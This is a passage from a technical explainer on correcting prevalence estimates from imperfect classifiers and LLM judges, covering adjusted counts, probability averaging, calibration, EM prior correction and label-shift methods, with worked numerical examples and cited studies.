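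Lee and colleagues then used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they estimated how often each of six models won. In each of 100 trials, they measured the judge's error rates on a random tenth of the pairs and applied the correction to the rest. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials but were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

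They also measured the error rates of seven judges on comparisons involving one of the six models, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than direct human labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

In another simulation, Lee and colleagues fixed the judge's error rates and set the true accuracy in the test set at 50%, then varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. ACC remained unbiased, and the other estimators they compared did not. This supports using one labelled set for many evaluations, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in all of them.

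Fiedler tested that condition on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two other models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each answer's reasoning with the final letter removed and judged whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler checked their judgments against the benchmark's answer key.

Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest to estimate accuracy. One version of ACC applied the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models, as a developer might when adding a new model to an existing evaluation. Another used separate rates for each model. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

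| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 / Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | ACC, shared rates | ACC, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
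| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's, so the raw gap had the wrong sign. When the same error rates are used for both models, the fpr cancels and ACC divides the raw gap by J. Here, dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gave about −33. Because J was positive, the division kept the wrong sign and made the gap more than twice as large. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so the wrong result looked conclusive.

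Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was so wide that it gave very little information. It ran from −64 to +53 points because J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers. A version of prediction-powered inference, which used labelled answers from each model, got the sign right but estimated the gap at about +15 points, three times its true size.

In the law results, the raw gap between the two models was accurate by luck. Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled. Dividing the 2.5-point gap by a small J then inflated it to 12.6 points.

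Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. In biology, this check found a clear difference with both judges. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet ACC with shared rates found a gap in Qwen's favour with both judges, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. Finding no difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing the rates.

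The same problem arises when an auditor compares a value's prevalence in two datasets. If the error rates are the same in both, dividing the difference between the counts by J gives the true difference, so the 7.5-point difference in the last section becomes 10 points. But in that section's other example, two datasets with a true prevalence of 10% had counts 2.7 points apart because their false positive rates differed. Correcting both counts with the first dataset's error rates gives estimates of 10% and 13.6%, which increases the false difference to 3.6 points.

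## Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels

ACC corrects a count after the threshold has already turned each probability into a yes or a no. Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) skips the threshold and reports the average probability over the audited corpus:

PCC = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where s is the probability, or score, that the classifier gives a text.

Suppose 1,000 texts each get a probability of 0.3, and 300 of them express the value. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels none of them positive, so counting labels gives an estimate of 0%, while averaging the probabilities gives the correct 30%. As *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out, counting labels treats every label as certain. The error therefore depends on how many texts have probabilities near the threshold, which can differ between datasets. Even trained annotators often disagree about values, so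 a good classifier should give many texts intermediate probabilities.

### When the average is right and when it isn't

If a classifier is calibrated on a corpus, the average probability it assigns to the texts equals the value's prevalence. Of the texts it gives a probability of 0.3, 30% carry the value, so their probabilities add up to the number of positives among them. The same holds for every other probability.

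For example, a classifier might give only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. It gives 0.8 to 80% of texts with the value and 20% of texts without it. It is calibrated on an annotated sample where half the texts have the value. The auditor then runs it on a corpus where only 10% do, but the texts within each class are of the same kind as before.

| | Annotated sample | Audited corpus |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 50% | 10% |
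| Texts scoring 0.8 | 50% | 26% |
| Share of those with the value | 80% | 31% |
| Texts scoring 0.2 | 50% | 74% |
| Share of those with the value | 20% | 2.7% |
| Plain count (CC) | 50% | 26% |
| Average probability (PCC) | 50% | 35.6% |

Both methods give exact estimates on the annotated sample but far too high ones on the audited corpus, where PCC is worse. The scores still reflect a sample where half the texts were positive. In the audited corpus, a text with a score of 0.8 should have only a 31% probability of being positive.

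Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, note that this pull towards the training prevalence is strongest for texts that are hard to classify. If a text gives no information about its class, its probability is the training prevalence. A classifier that gave every text 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on the annotated sample above, but its average would be 50% on any corpus.

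The size of the pull depends on D, the mean score of texts with the value minus the mean score of texts without it. For a classifier calibrated on a sample with prevalence π₀, under prior probability shift,

expected PCC = π₀ + D × (π − π₀)

In the example, the mean scores are 0.68 and 0.32, so D is 0.36. The true prevalence is 40 points below the annotated one, but the average falls by only 14.4 points. Differences between corpora shrink by the same factor. If two corpora have prevalences of 10% and 30%, the difference is 12 points with the plain count and 7.2 with PCC.

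D equals Youden's J averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so it can't exceed J at the best threshold. Averaging probabilities therefore shrinks contrasts at least as much as counting at that threshold does. According to Yeste and Rosso, Forman argued that probability averages are biased in the same way as counts when prevalence differs.

When a value is rare, PCC can be more accurate than counting labels but still miss most of a change in prevalence. Suppose the auditor recalibrates the same classifier on a sample with a prevalence of 10%, so that its two scores become 0.31 and 0.027. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.5, so the count is zero on every corpus, while PCC is exact at 10%. But D has fallen to 0.17, so if prevalence doubles to 20%, PCC rises only to 11.7%.

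All this assumes prior probability shift. Under covariate shift, the probabilities stay calibrated and the average needs no correction, so Card and Smith favour calibrated averages for many annotation projects.

### Correcting the average

The expected average is a mixture of the two classes' mean scores. Writing m₁ for the mean score of texts with the value and m₀ for the mean score of those without it,

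expected average = π × m₁ + (1 − π) × m₀

Solving for π gives the probabilistic adjusted count (PACC):

π = (average − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

In the example, this is (0.356 − 0.32) / 0.36, which gives the true 10%. As with ACC, the auditor measures m₁ and m₀ on labelled texts that the classifier was not trained on.

PACC is ACC applied to a classifier that labels texts at random, using each text's score as the probability of assigning the positive label. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) describes scores this way. Such a classifier would give a text scoring 0.8 the positive label 80% of the time. Its tpr would be m₁ and its fpr would be m₀, so ACC's formula would become PACC's.

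PACC doesn't need calibrated probabilities. If the classifier's two scores were 0.99 and 0.60 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, m₁ and m₀ would change along with the average, and the result would still be 10%. PACC does need m₁ and m₀ to be the same in the audited corpus as in the annotated sample. Igiraneza and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, that the whole distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Both conditions are weaker than full prior probability shift, because the texts themselves can change as long as their scores don't. But if texts without the value had a mean score of 0.34 in the audited corpus instead of 0.32, PACC would give 15% instead of 10%.

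How the auditor picks texts to label can also distort m₁ and m₀. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* warns against estimating the distribution of scores within each class directly from a sample that over-represents some scores. Suppose the auditor of the two-score classifier labels three high-scoring texts for every low-scoring one. The estimates of m₁ and m₀ are then about 0.75 and 0.46, and PACC gives a negative prevalence for the audited corpus. Weighting each labelled text by the inverse of its chance of selection removes this error.

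The corrected average describes the corpus as a whole, not any single text. Applied to individual scores, the PACC formula would turn 0.8 into 1.33 and 0.2 into −0.33. These values average to 10% across the corpus, but they aren't probabilities. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) builds on PACC to recalibrate individual probabilities for a new prevalence. EM prior correction also adjusts individual probabilities.

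### Whether averaging reduces the variance

With only two scores, ACC and PACC always give the same estimate, because the label contains everything the score does. They differ when there are more scores. Here is another invented classifier, also calibrated on a sample where half the texts carry the value:

| Score | Share of texts with the value | Share of texts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 5% |
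| 0.6 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 45% |

Suppose the true prevalence is 1%, the audited corpus is very large, and the auditor has labelled 1,000 texts that lack the value. ACC with a threshold of 0.5 has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. PACC reduces this to 2.2 points because it gives less weight to texts near the threshold. But ACC with a threshold of 0.75 has the lowest error, 1.7 points, because only 5% of the texts that lack the value score above 0.75. For a rare value, an auditor can gain more from raising the threshold than from averaging probabilities.

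Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, chose PACC over ACC for their system because they considered it more robust with few samples. The example above suggests that this advantage depends on the threshold and the prevalence.

PACC also keeps only the mean of each class's scores. Igiraneza and colleagues' method, Precise Quantifier, sorts the scores into bins and estimates how often each class's scores fall into each bin. It gave narrower intervals than existing methods when the classifier separated the classes well and the labelled set was large relative to the test set. Auditors of training data, however, usually have only a few thousand labelled texts for a corpus of millions.

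### How PCC and PACC compared in tests

*Quantification via Probability Estimators* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2010) introduced both methods, as "probability average" and "scaled probability average". Earlier researchers had dismissed using probabilities without analysing the idea in depth. Bella and colleagues concluded that an average with very simple scaling performs reasonably well, and that probabilities capture more of the problem than a threshold does.

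González and colleagues consider the evidence for correcting averages less conclusive than the evidence for correcting counts. They report that PACC beat PCC in Bella and colleagues' experiments and in a second study from 2010, but did worse than PCC in Gao and Sebastiani's 2016 study of sentiment in tweets. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) re-evaluated the methods from the 2016 study and got dramatically different results, so the earlier study is weak evidence against PACC.

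PCC can still be more accurate than PACC when prevalence has hardly changed. With the four-score classifier, a prevalence near 50%, and 1,000 labelled texts of each kind, PACC has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the classifier is calibrated on the annotated sample, PCC's bias stays below that until prevalence has moved by about 2.4 points. An auditor comparing very different datasets should expect larger shifts.

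### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Neural networks often need recalibration, as Yeste and Rosso note. Platt scaling does this by fitting a curve to labelled texts held out from training. It starts from the classifier's log-odds z, the logarithm of s / (1 − s), and replaces the score with

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × z + B)))

The auditor chooses A and B to make the human labels as probable as possible. A stretches or compresses the scores, and B moves them all up or down. Choosing B this way makes the average of the new probabilities on the fitting sample exactly equal the share of positives there, even if the curve has the wrong shape and individual probabilities are inaccurate.

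Temperature scaling has a single setting, T, which divides the log-odds:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which helps when the classifier is overconfident. But no temperature can move a probability across 0.5, so if only 30% of the texts given a probability of 0.6 carry the value, changing the temperature can't lower their probability to 0.3.

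Temperature scaling can also distort the total for a rare value. With T = 2, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and 0.02 becomes 0.125. This setting might suit a balanced sample, but in a corpus where nearly every text has a score of 0.02, it would raise the average from about 2% to about 12.5%. Platt scaling is safer for estimating prevalence because B adjusts the average to match the labelled share.

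### Checking calibration

To check calibration, an auditor sorts held-out labelled texts into bins by probability and compares each bin's average probability with its share of positives. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, with each bin weighted by the number of texts in it:

ECE = Σ (texts in bin / all texts) × | average probability − share of positives |

Without the absolute value, the same sum gives the bias of PCC on those texts. The bias is therefore never larger than the ECE, and it can be much smaller if bins that are too high cancel out bins that are too low. But a small ECE can still be large compared with the share of texts that carry a rare value. If 1% of texts carry the value and every probability is two percentage points too high, the ECE is 0.02, but PCC gives 3%, three times the true share.

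A classifier can also have a low ECE on a mixed sample while being miscalibrated on parts of it. Suppose half the texts come from forums and half from news, and the classifier gives every text a probability of 0.3. If 20% of the forum texts and 40% of the news texts carry the value, the overall ECE is zero. But PCC estimates 30% for each source, missing the 20-point difference between them. Auditors who want to compare sources therefore need to check calibration within each one.

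A correct total also doesn't show that the individual probabilities are accurate. In *Aggregative quantification for regression*, Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2014) imagine randomly shuffling a good model's predictions among the cases. The individual predictions become very poor, but their distribution, and therefore their average, stays the same.

### Probabilities from a language model

An auditor who prompts a language model can get probabilities in several ways. The most direct is to ask a yes-or-no question about each text and read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If the service doesn't provide these probabilities, the auditor can ask the model to state a percentage, or ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes"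 answers.

If the model always gives its more probable answer, counting its labels is CC with a threshold of 0.5. If it draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, the count has the same expected value as PCC, even with one answer per text. When nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, CC and PCC give almost the same estimate, so averaging gains little.

None of these scores necessarily matches the annotators' judgments. The probability of the word "yes" is how likely the model is to write it, and trained annotators may mark a quite different share of the texts with that probability. The auditor can fit Platt scaling to the annotated sample, or use PACC, but both rely on the model's scores having the same relation to the labels in the audited corpus as in the annotated sample.

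For example, suppose a language model tends to mistake a polite style for an appeal to civility. Of the annotated texts it scores at 0.9, 70% appeal to civility. The audited corpus is more polite throughout, so only 40% of its texts with that score appeal to civility. If Platt scaling fitted to the annotated sample turns 0.9 into 0.7, PCC overstates the share among those corpus texts by 30 percentage points.

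## Re-estimating prevalence with the EM algorithm

An auditor needs the prevalence in the audited corpus to correct each text's probability, but calculating that prevalence requires averaging the corrected probabilities. EM prior correction therefore estimates both iteratively. It starts with a guess at the prevalence, adjusts the probabilities to fit that guess, and averages them to get a better guess, repeating the process until the guess stops changing.

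Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published the procedure in 2002. It is also called SLD, after the initials of their surnames, or EMQ. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, explain that it arose from their work sorting the pixels of satellite images into 11 kinds of land cover, such as forest and roads. A classifier trained on one map did not suit another, because the share of each kind of land cover differed.

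### Correcting one probability

Bayes' rule splits the odds that a text carries the value into two factors. One depends on the text, and the other on the prevalence π₀ in the annotated sample:

s / (1 − s) = [ p(x | value) / p(x | no value) ] × [ π₀ / (1 − π₀) ]

Under prior probability shift, the first factor is the same in both datasets. Moving to a corpus with prevalence π therefore changes only the second factor:

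new odds = old odds × [ π / (1 − π) ] / [ π₀ / (1 − π₀) ]

Written as a probability, this is

s′ = s × (π/π₀) / [ s × (π/π₀) + (1 − s) × (1 − π)/(1 − π₀) ]

The two-score classifier from the last section was trained on a sample where half the texts carried the value. In that sample, a score of 0.8 means the odds that a text carries the value are 4 to 1. If only 10% of the audited corpus carries the value, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/9. The odds for a text with the same score then fall to 4/9, a probability of 31%.

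### The two alternating steps

With several categories, the auditor needs each category's share in the annotated sample, π₀(j), and the classifier's probability s(i, j) that text i belongs to category j.

1. Set each estimated share π(j) to π₀(j).
2. For every text, multiply each s(i, j) by π(j)/π₀(j), then divide by the sum over categories so that the text's probabilities add up to 1.
3. Set each π(j) to the average of the new probabilities for category j.
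4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing. Step 2 always starts from the original probabilities.

EM (expectation-maximisation) is a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities, here the labels. Step 2 is the expectation step and step 3 is the maximisation step. An auditor would run the procedure once for the seven categories of Obi and colleagues, and 19 times for Schwartz's 19 yes-or-no values, with two categories in each run.

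In the two-score example, 26% of the audited corpus scores 0.8, 74% scores 0.2, and the true prevalence is 10%. The first round leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it gives the same estimate as PCC.

| Round | Probability for texts scoring 0.8 | Probability for texts scoring 0.2 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 35.6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 21.7% |
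| 4 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 18.5% |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 13.0% |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 10.1% |

The estimate converges slowly to 10%. An auditor who stopped as soon as a round moved the estimate by less than one percentage point would report 13%. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) stops when the shares change by less than one in a million on average, or after 1,000 rounds. In this example, that rule would take a little over 50 rounds.

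### Why this is a maximum-likelihood estimate

A maximum-likelihood estimate is the value that makes the observed data most probable. The two-score classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of texts with the value and 20% of texts without it. If the prevalence is π, the expected share of texts scoring 0.8 is 0.20 + 0.60 × π. The observed share is 26%, which equals the expected share when π is 10%, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the prevalence is 10%.

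For any set of scores, EM maximises

log-likelihood = Σ log[ π × s/π₀ + (1 − π) × (1 − s)/(1 − π₀) ]

up to a constant that doesn't depend on π. By Bayes' rule, s/π₀ is proportional to the probability of the text among texts with the value, and (1 − s)/(1 − π₀) to its probability among the rest. The formula again assumes prior probability shift, because it applies these proportions from the annotated sample to the audited corpus.

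Each term is the logarithm of a straight-line function of π, so the curve never bends upwards. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) shows that with two classes the curve has exactly one peak if at least one text is more probable in one class than in the other. The peak can lie at 0 or 1. In the example, it lies at 0 whenever 20% or less of the corpus scores 0.8. ACC would then give zero or a negative number. EM's estimates always stay between 0 and 1, so for rare values they have the same upward bias as clipped ACC.

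Saerens and Decaestecker note in their talk that the procedure can get stuck if it puts every text in the same class. If the estimated prevalence is exactly zero, every probability becomes zero, and so does their average, which is the next estimate. Starting from the annotated share avoids this if that share is above zero.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood curve has no false peaks with several categories either, so any standard convex optimiser can replace EM's two steps. Several prevalence estimates may still tie for the highest likelihood. For example, if a classifier gives civility and empathy texts the same distribution of scores, shifting estimated prevalence from one to the other leaves the likelihood unchanged. ACC's system of equations has no unique solution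 in that case either.

### How EM relates to ACC and to label-shift methods

With two scores, EM and ACC give the same answer, because both solve 0.20 + 0.60 × π = 0.26. According to Saerens and Decaestecker, Tasche showed that both methods are Fisher consistent, which means they recover the true shares when given the exact distributions.

EM and ACC differ when there are more scores, because EM uses how much more common each score is in one class than in the other. In the last section's four-score example, if the auditor recalibrates the scores with the same labelled texts, EM's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, slightly lower than ACC's at its better threshold. At low prevalence, EM gives most weight to the highest scores, so the auditor doesn't have to find the best threshold.

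Machine-learning researchers arrived at a version of ACC from another direction. Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola published Black Box Shift Estimation in 2018. They wanted to retrain a classifier for a new dataset, so they estimated how much more or less weight each category should get. The weight w(j) is the category's new share divided by its old one. Let C(i, j) be the share of the annotated sample that the classifier puts in category i and that truly belongs to category j. Then

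share labelled i in the new data = C(i, 1) × w(1) + … + C(i, k) × w(k)

In the two-score example, the equations are 0.26 = 0.4 × w(value) + 0.1 × w(no value) and 0.74 = 0.1 × w(value) + 0.4 × w(no value). The solution is w(value) = 0.2 and w(no value) = 1.8. Multiplying 0.2 by the value's 50% share of the annotated sample gives 10%, the same as ACC. A "soft" version uses probabilities instead of labels and corresponds to PACC. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) lists the two conditions: every category in the new data must occur in the annotated sample, and the matrix C must have full rank.

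Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, asked why maximum likelihood usually beats Lipton's method. They ran both on synthetic data and two image datasets, with 100 simulated datasets for each size of shift. Maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the shift. When they gave maximum likelihood only the information in the confusion matrix, the two methods had about the same error. The advantage therefore comes from using finer-grained scores, not from maximising a likelihood instead of solving equations.

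### What miscalibration does

Unlike ACC and PACC, EM infers the classifier's behaviour on each class from the probabilities it reports. Suppose the two-score classifier sorts texts the same way as before, but reports 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. EM then assumes true and false positive rates of 90% and 10%. It converges to the solution of 0.10 + 0.80 × π = 0.26, which is 20%, twice the true prevalence.

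Here are EM's estimates for several pairs of scores, with the annotated sample still at 50%:

| True prevalence | Scores 0.78 and 0.22 | 0.80 and 0.20 (calibrated) | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 30% | 31.3% | 35% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

Scores that are off by only 0.02 make a value with a prevalence of 1% seem absent or four times as common as it is. The error is zero at a prevalence of 50% because these scores are too extreme or too moderate by equal amounts on both sides of 0.5. In a similar example, Garg and colleagues show that the error is proportional to the miscalibration and to the distance between the old and new prevalence. Estimates for rare values are therefore worst when the auditor has balanced the annotated sample.

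Scores that are too high overall can cause an error even without any shift. Suppose an annotated sample has a prevalence of 10% and calibrated scores of 0.31 and 0.027, but the classifier reports 0.40 and 0.05 instead. The auditor runs EM on a corpus with the same mix of texts. The first average is 14.1%, although the prevalence is still 10%. EM raises all the probabilities to match the higher estimate, which raises the next average, and the estimate eventually converges to 34.6%.

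Alexandari and colleagues guard against this problem by setting π₀ to the classifier's average probability on held-out labelled data instead of the share of positive labels. In the example, π₀ and the estimate for the corpus are both 14.1%, so their ratio is 1. Multiplying the share of positive labels by this ratio gives the correct 10%.

### Calibrating first

Alexandari and colleagues tested EM with different calibration methods on images of digits, everyday objects and eyes. Temperature scaling often left probabilities that were too high or too low on average. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds an adjustable offset for each category. With two categories, it is the same as Platt scaling, so an auditor with yes-or-no values can use Platt scaling.

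The table shows the median squared error in the ratio of new to old shares, in thousandths. The object photographs had ten categories, 8,000 labelled images for calibration, and extreme shifts. The eye scans had five grades of disease and 1,500 labelled images, and the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. "Matrix" is the soft version of Lipton's method.

| Calibration | Photographs, EM | Photographs, matrix | Eye scans, EM | Eye scans, matrix |
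|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 0.9 | 56.7 | 25.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.9 | 0.9 | 52.7 | 21.7 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 14.2 |

Calibration improved EM from clearly worse than the matrix method to better, but had much less effect on the matrix method. In some cases, such as when the share of healthy eyes fell to 50%, EM did better even without calibration.

The choice of π₀ mattered most when calibration left a bias. Alexandari and colleagues used EM to correct the labels of individual eye scans after temperature scaling. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points when they set π₀ to the average probability, but fell by 65 points in one test and 92 in another when they set it to the labelled share. With bias-corrected calibration, the choice made no difference, because the average probability then matches the labelled share.

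The classifier needs to be calibrated even when the corpus is large. Garg and colleagues split EM's error into a part that shrinks as the number of unlabelled texts grows and a part that depends on miscalibration. Only more labelled texts or a better calibration method can reduce the error from miscalibration, which will usually be the larger part in an audit of millions of texts with a few thousand labels.

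### The reassessment on news text

Esuli and colleagues tested EM on text, using 517,978 Reuters news stories in 37 topics. In each run they drew 1,000 stories for training and 1,000 for testing, each set with a random mix of topics. They used four kinds of classifier, three of them both with and without Platt scaling, for 143,500 runs in total. The table shows how much EM changed the average error in the estimated shares compared with plain counting.

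| Categories | Calibrated classifiers | Uncalibrated classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −43.5% | +72.7% |
| 5 | +12.7% | +61.6% |
| 10 | +50.4% | +185.4% |
| 20 | +133.4% | +340.5% |
| 37 | +251.0% | +537.7% |

With two categories, whether EM helped depended on calibration. For logistic regression, a common classifier that many researchers consider already well calibrated, EM raised the error by 137% without Platt scaling and lowered it by 78% with Platt scaling. These errors were small, with EM lowering the average for the calibrated two-category classifiers from 0.009 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Value classifiers make many more mistakes than topic classifiers, so these percentages may not apply to them.

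With many categories, EM often reduced the estimated prevalence of the smaller ones to zero and converged more slowly. With calibrated classifiers, it took 17 rounds on average for two categories and 415 for 37 categories, and 9% of the 37-category runs had not converged after 1,000 rounds. Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only for calibrated classifiers and about five categories or fewer. By that rule, an auditor should prefer EM for Schwartz's yes-or-no labels and be cautious about using it on the seven categories of Obi and colleagues.

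The number of categories may be only part of the cause. With 37 topics, a training set of 1,000 stories has about 27 per topic, which is very little for calibration. Alexandari and colleagues had at least 7,000 labelled images for 100 categories, and with bias-corrected calibration and extreme shifts, EM's squared error was about a quarter of the matrix method's. Esuli and colleagues also set π₀ to the labelled share, which Alexandari and colleagues had found harmful for uncalibrated scores. That choice could have caused some of the damage in the right-hand column.

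How people choose the labelled texts also affects how well EM works. In active learning, a classifier picks the texts that people label next, such as those it finds most relevant or most uncertain. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, found that EM did not improve the probabilities for individual texts when the labelled texts were selected this way. They attributed the failure to how the selected texts were distributed, not to the size of the shift in prevalence. Saerens and his co-authors had assumed that training examples are chosen only by their labels, so that each class keeps its usual mix of texts.

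### Estimates that come with intervals

EM returns a single number, but the likelihood it maximises also shows how well other values of π fit. With large samples, Tasche gives the variance of the estimate as

variance = π² × (1 − π)² / ( n × variance of the corrected probabilities )

where n is the number of texts in the audited corpus. A classifier that separates the classes well gives corrected probabilities that vary more, and so a more precise estimate. In Tasche's example, with 100 texts and a prevalence of 20%, a weak classifier gives a standard error of 10.2 percentage points and a much stronger one gives 5.7. A method that matches only the average score has standard errors of 10.8 and 6.4 points.

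Keith and O'Connor (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generative Models for Inferring Document Class Prevalence*, use this likelihood to calculate intervals for prevalence. They divide a classifier's probabilities by the class shares in the training data to get how probable each text is within each class. They then combine these values across a group of documents to calculate the likelihood of each possible prevalence. An auditor can apply this method to an existing classifier. In the paper's tests, the intervals contained the true prevalence more often than those of an alternative method, and the estimates were much more robust to changes in prevalence.

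Such an interval assumes the classifier's probabilities are exactly calibrated, so it can be far too narrow for a large corpus. With a million texts, the formula gives the two-score example a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If the auditor estimated the classifier's error rates from 500 labelled texts of each kind, the uncertainty in those rates alone adds a standard error of 2.7 points. The 95% interval should then run from about 5% to 15%, rather than from 9.9% to 10.1%.

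Precise Quantifier, the Bayesian binning method of Igiraneza and colleagues, includes this second source of uncertainty by treating both the prevalence and each class's bin shares as unknown. The labelled texts provide evidence about the bin shares. The audited corpus provides evidence about both, because its total in each bin must be a mixture of the two classes. The method samples thousands of combinations of the unknowns in proportion to how well they fit both datasets, then reports a range containing, for example, 90% of the sampled prevalences.

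Precise Quantifier doesn't need calibrated scores because it learns the bin shares from labels. Igiraneza and colleagues recommend putting the same number of labelled texts in each bin, which they found more robust to systematic errors in the scores than using bins of equal width.

By default, Precise Quantifier starts by assuming that every prevalence from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which can make its estimates for rare values too high. Suppose no text in the corpus carries the value, and the labelled sample is small enough that the standard error is 0.9 points, as in the earlier ACC example. Even if a prevalence of exactly zero fits the data best, the average of the plausible prevalences is about 0.7%. An auditor who expects most values to be rare could use a starting assumption that favours low prevalences, and should then report how much it changes the result.

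## When the audited data differ from the annotated sample

Without labels from the audited corpus, an auditor has to assume that some relation between texts and labels in the annotated sample also holds there. In the earlier two-score example, 26% of the audited corpus scores 0.8 and the rest scores 0.2. If the true and false positive rates are still 80% and 20%, the prevalence is 10%. If a text scoring 0.8 still has an 80% chance of carrying the value, and one scoring 0.2 a 20% chance, the prevalence is 35.6%. Both calculations use the same scores, so the auditor can't tell which is right by scoring more texts.

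| Method | What must be the same in both datasets | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | The tpr and fpr | Prior probability shift |
| PACC | The mean score of texts with the value, and of texts without it | Prior probability shift |
| EM | How common each score is within each class | Prior probability shift |
| Calibrated average (PCC) | The share of texts with the value at each score | Covariate shift |
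| Reweighting the labelled texts | The probability that a given text carries the value | Covariate shift |

The two assumptions also lead to different estimates when the scores change. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick point out that an average of calibrated probabilities can't fall outside their range. If the probabilities run from 20% to 60%, every estimate must also be between 20% and 60%. Methods for prior probability shift instead amplify the change, and their estimates can end up clipped at 0% or 100%. In the two-score example, PCC moves 14.4 points from the annotated share of 50% and PACC moves 40, and the gap between them would be wider with a weaker classifier.

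### Labels that precede the text and labels that readers assign

Card and Smith argue that the choice should depend on how the labels came about. They call a label intrinsic if it exists before the text does. An author's identity is the standard example, because each author's habits of style and vocabulary shape the text. If one author wrote a larger share of a second collection but everyone's style stayed the same, the collections would differ by prior probability shift.

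Readers assign other labels after the text is written, and Card and Smith call these labels extrinsic. For example, a researcher may ask annotators whether a news article frames an issue in economic terms, a category the journalist may never have considered. Card and Smith describe annotation as a function that takes a text and returns a probability for each label. If 30% of trained annotators would apply a label to a text, that label's probability is 0.3, and their disagreement is information rather than error. The label's prevalence is the average of these probabilities over the corpus. If annotators respond only to the text, the function is the same for every corpus, and prevalence can change only because the mix of texts changes, which is called covariate shift.

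The assumption of prior probability shift is hard to defend for such labels, because a change in subject matter changes the texts within each class. Card and Smith note that Hopkins and King took the opposite view of blogs, arguing that bloggers first decide on a sentiment and then write the post.

Card and Smith tested their argument on four datasets. They trained classifiers on either 500 or 2,000 to 4,000 labelled texts from one period, then estimated the share of positives in a later period.

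| Dataset | Label | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Whether annotators found a frame such as economics or morality | Extrinsic |
| Amazon reviews | Whether readers found the review helpful | Extrinsic |
| Yelp reviews | Which of two cities the review came from | Intrinsic |
| Tweets | Whether the tweet had a positive or negative emoticon, since removed | Intrinsic |

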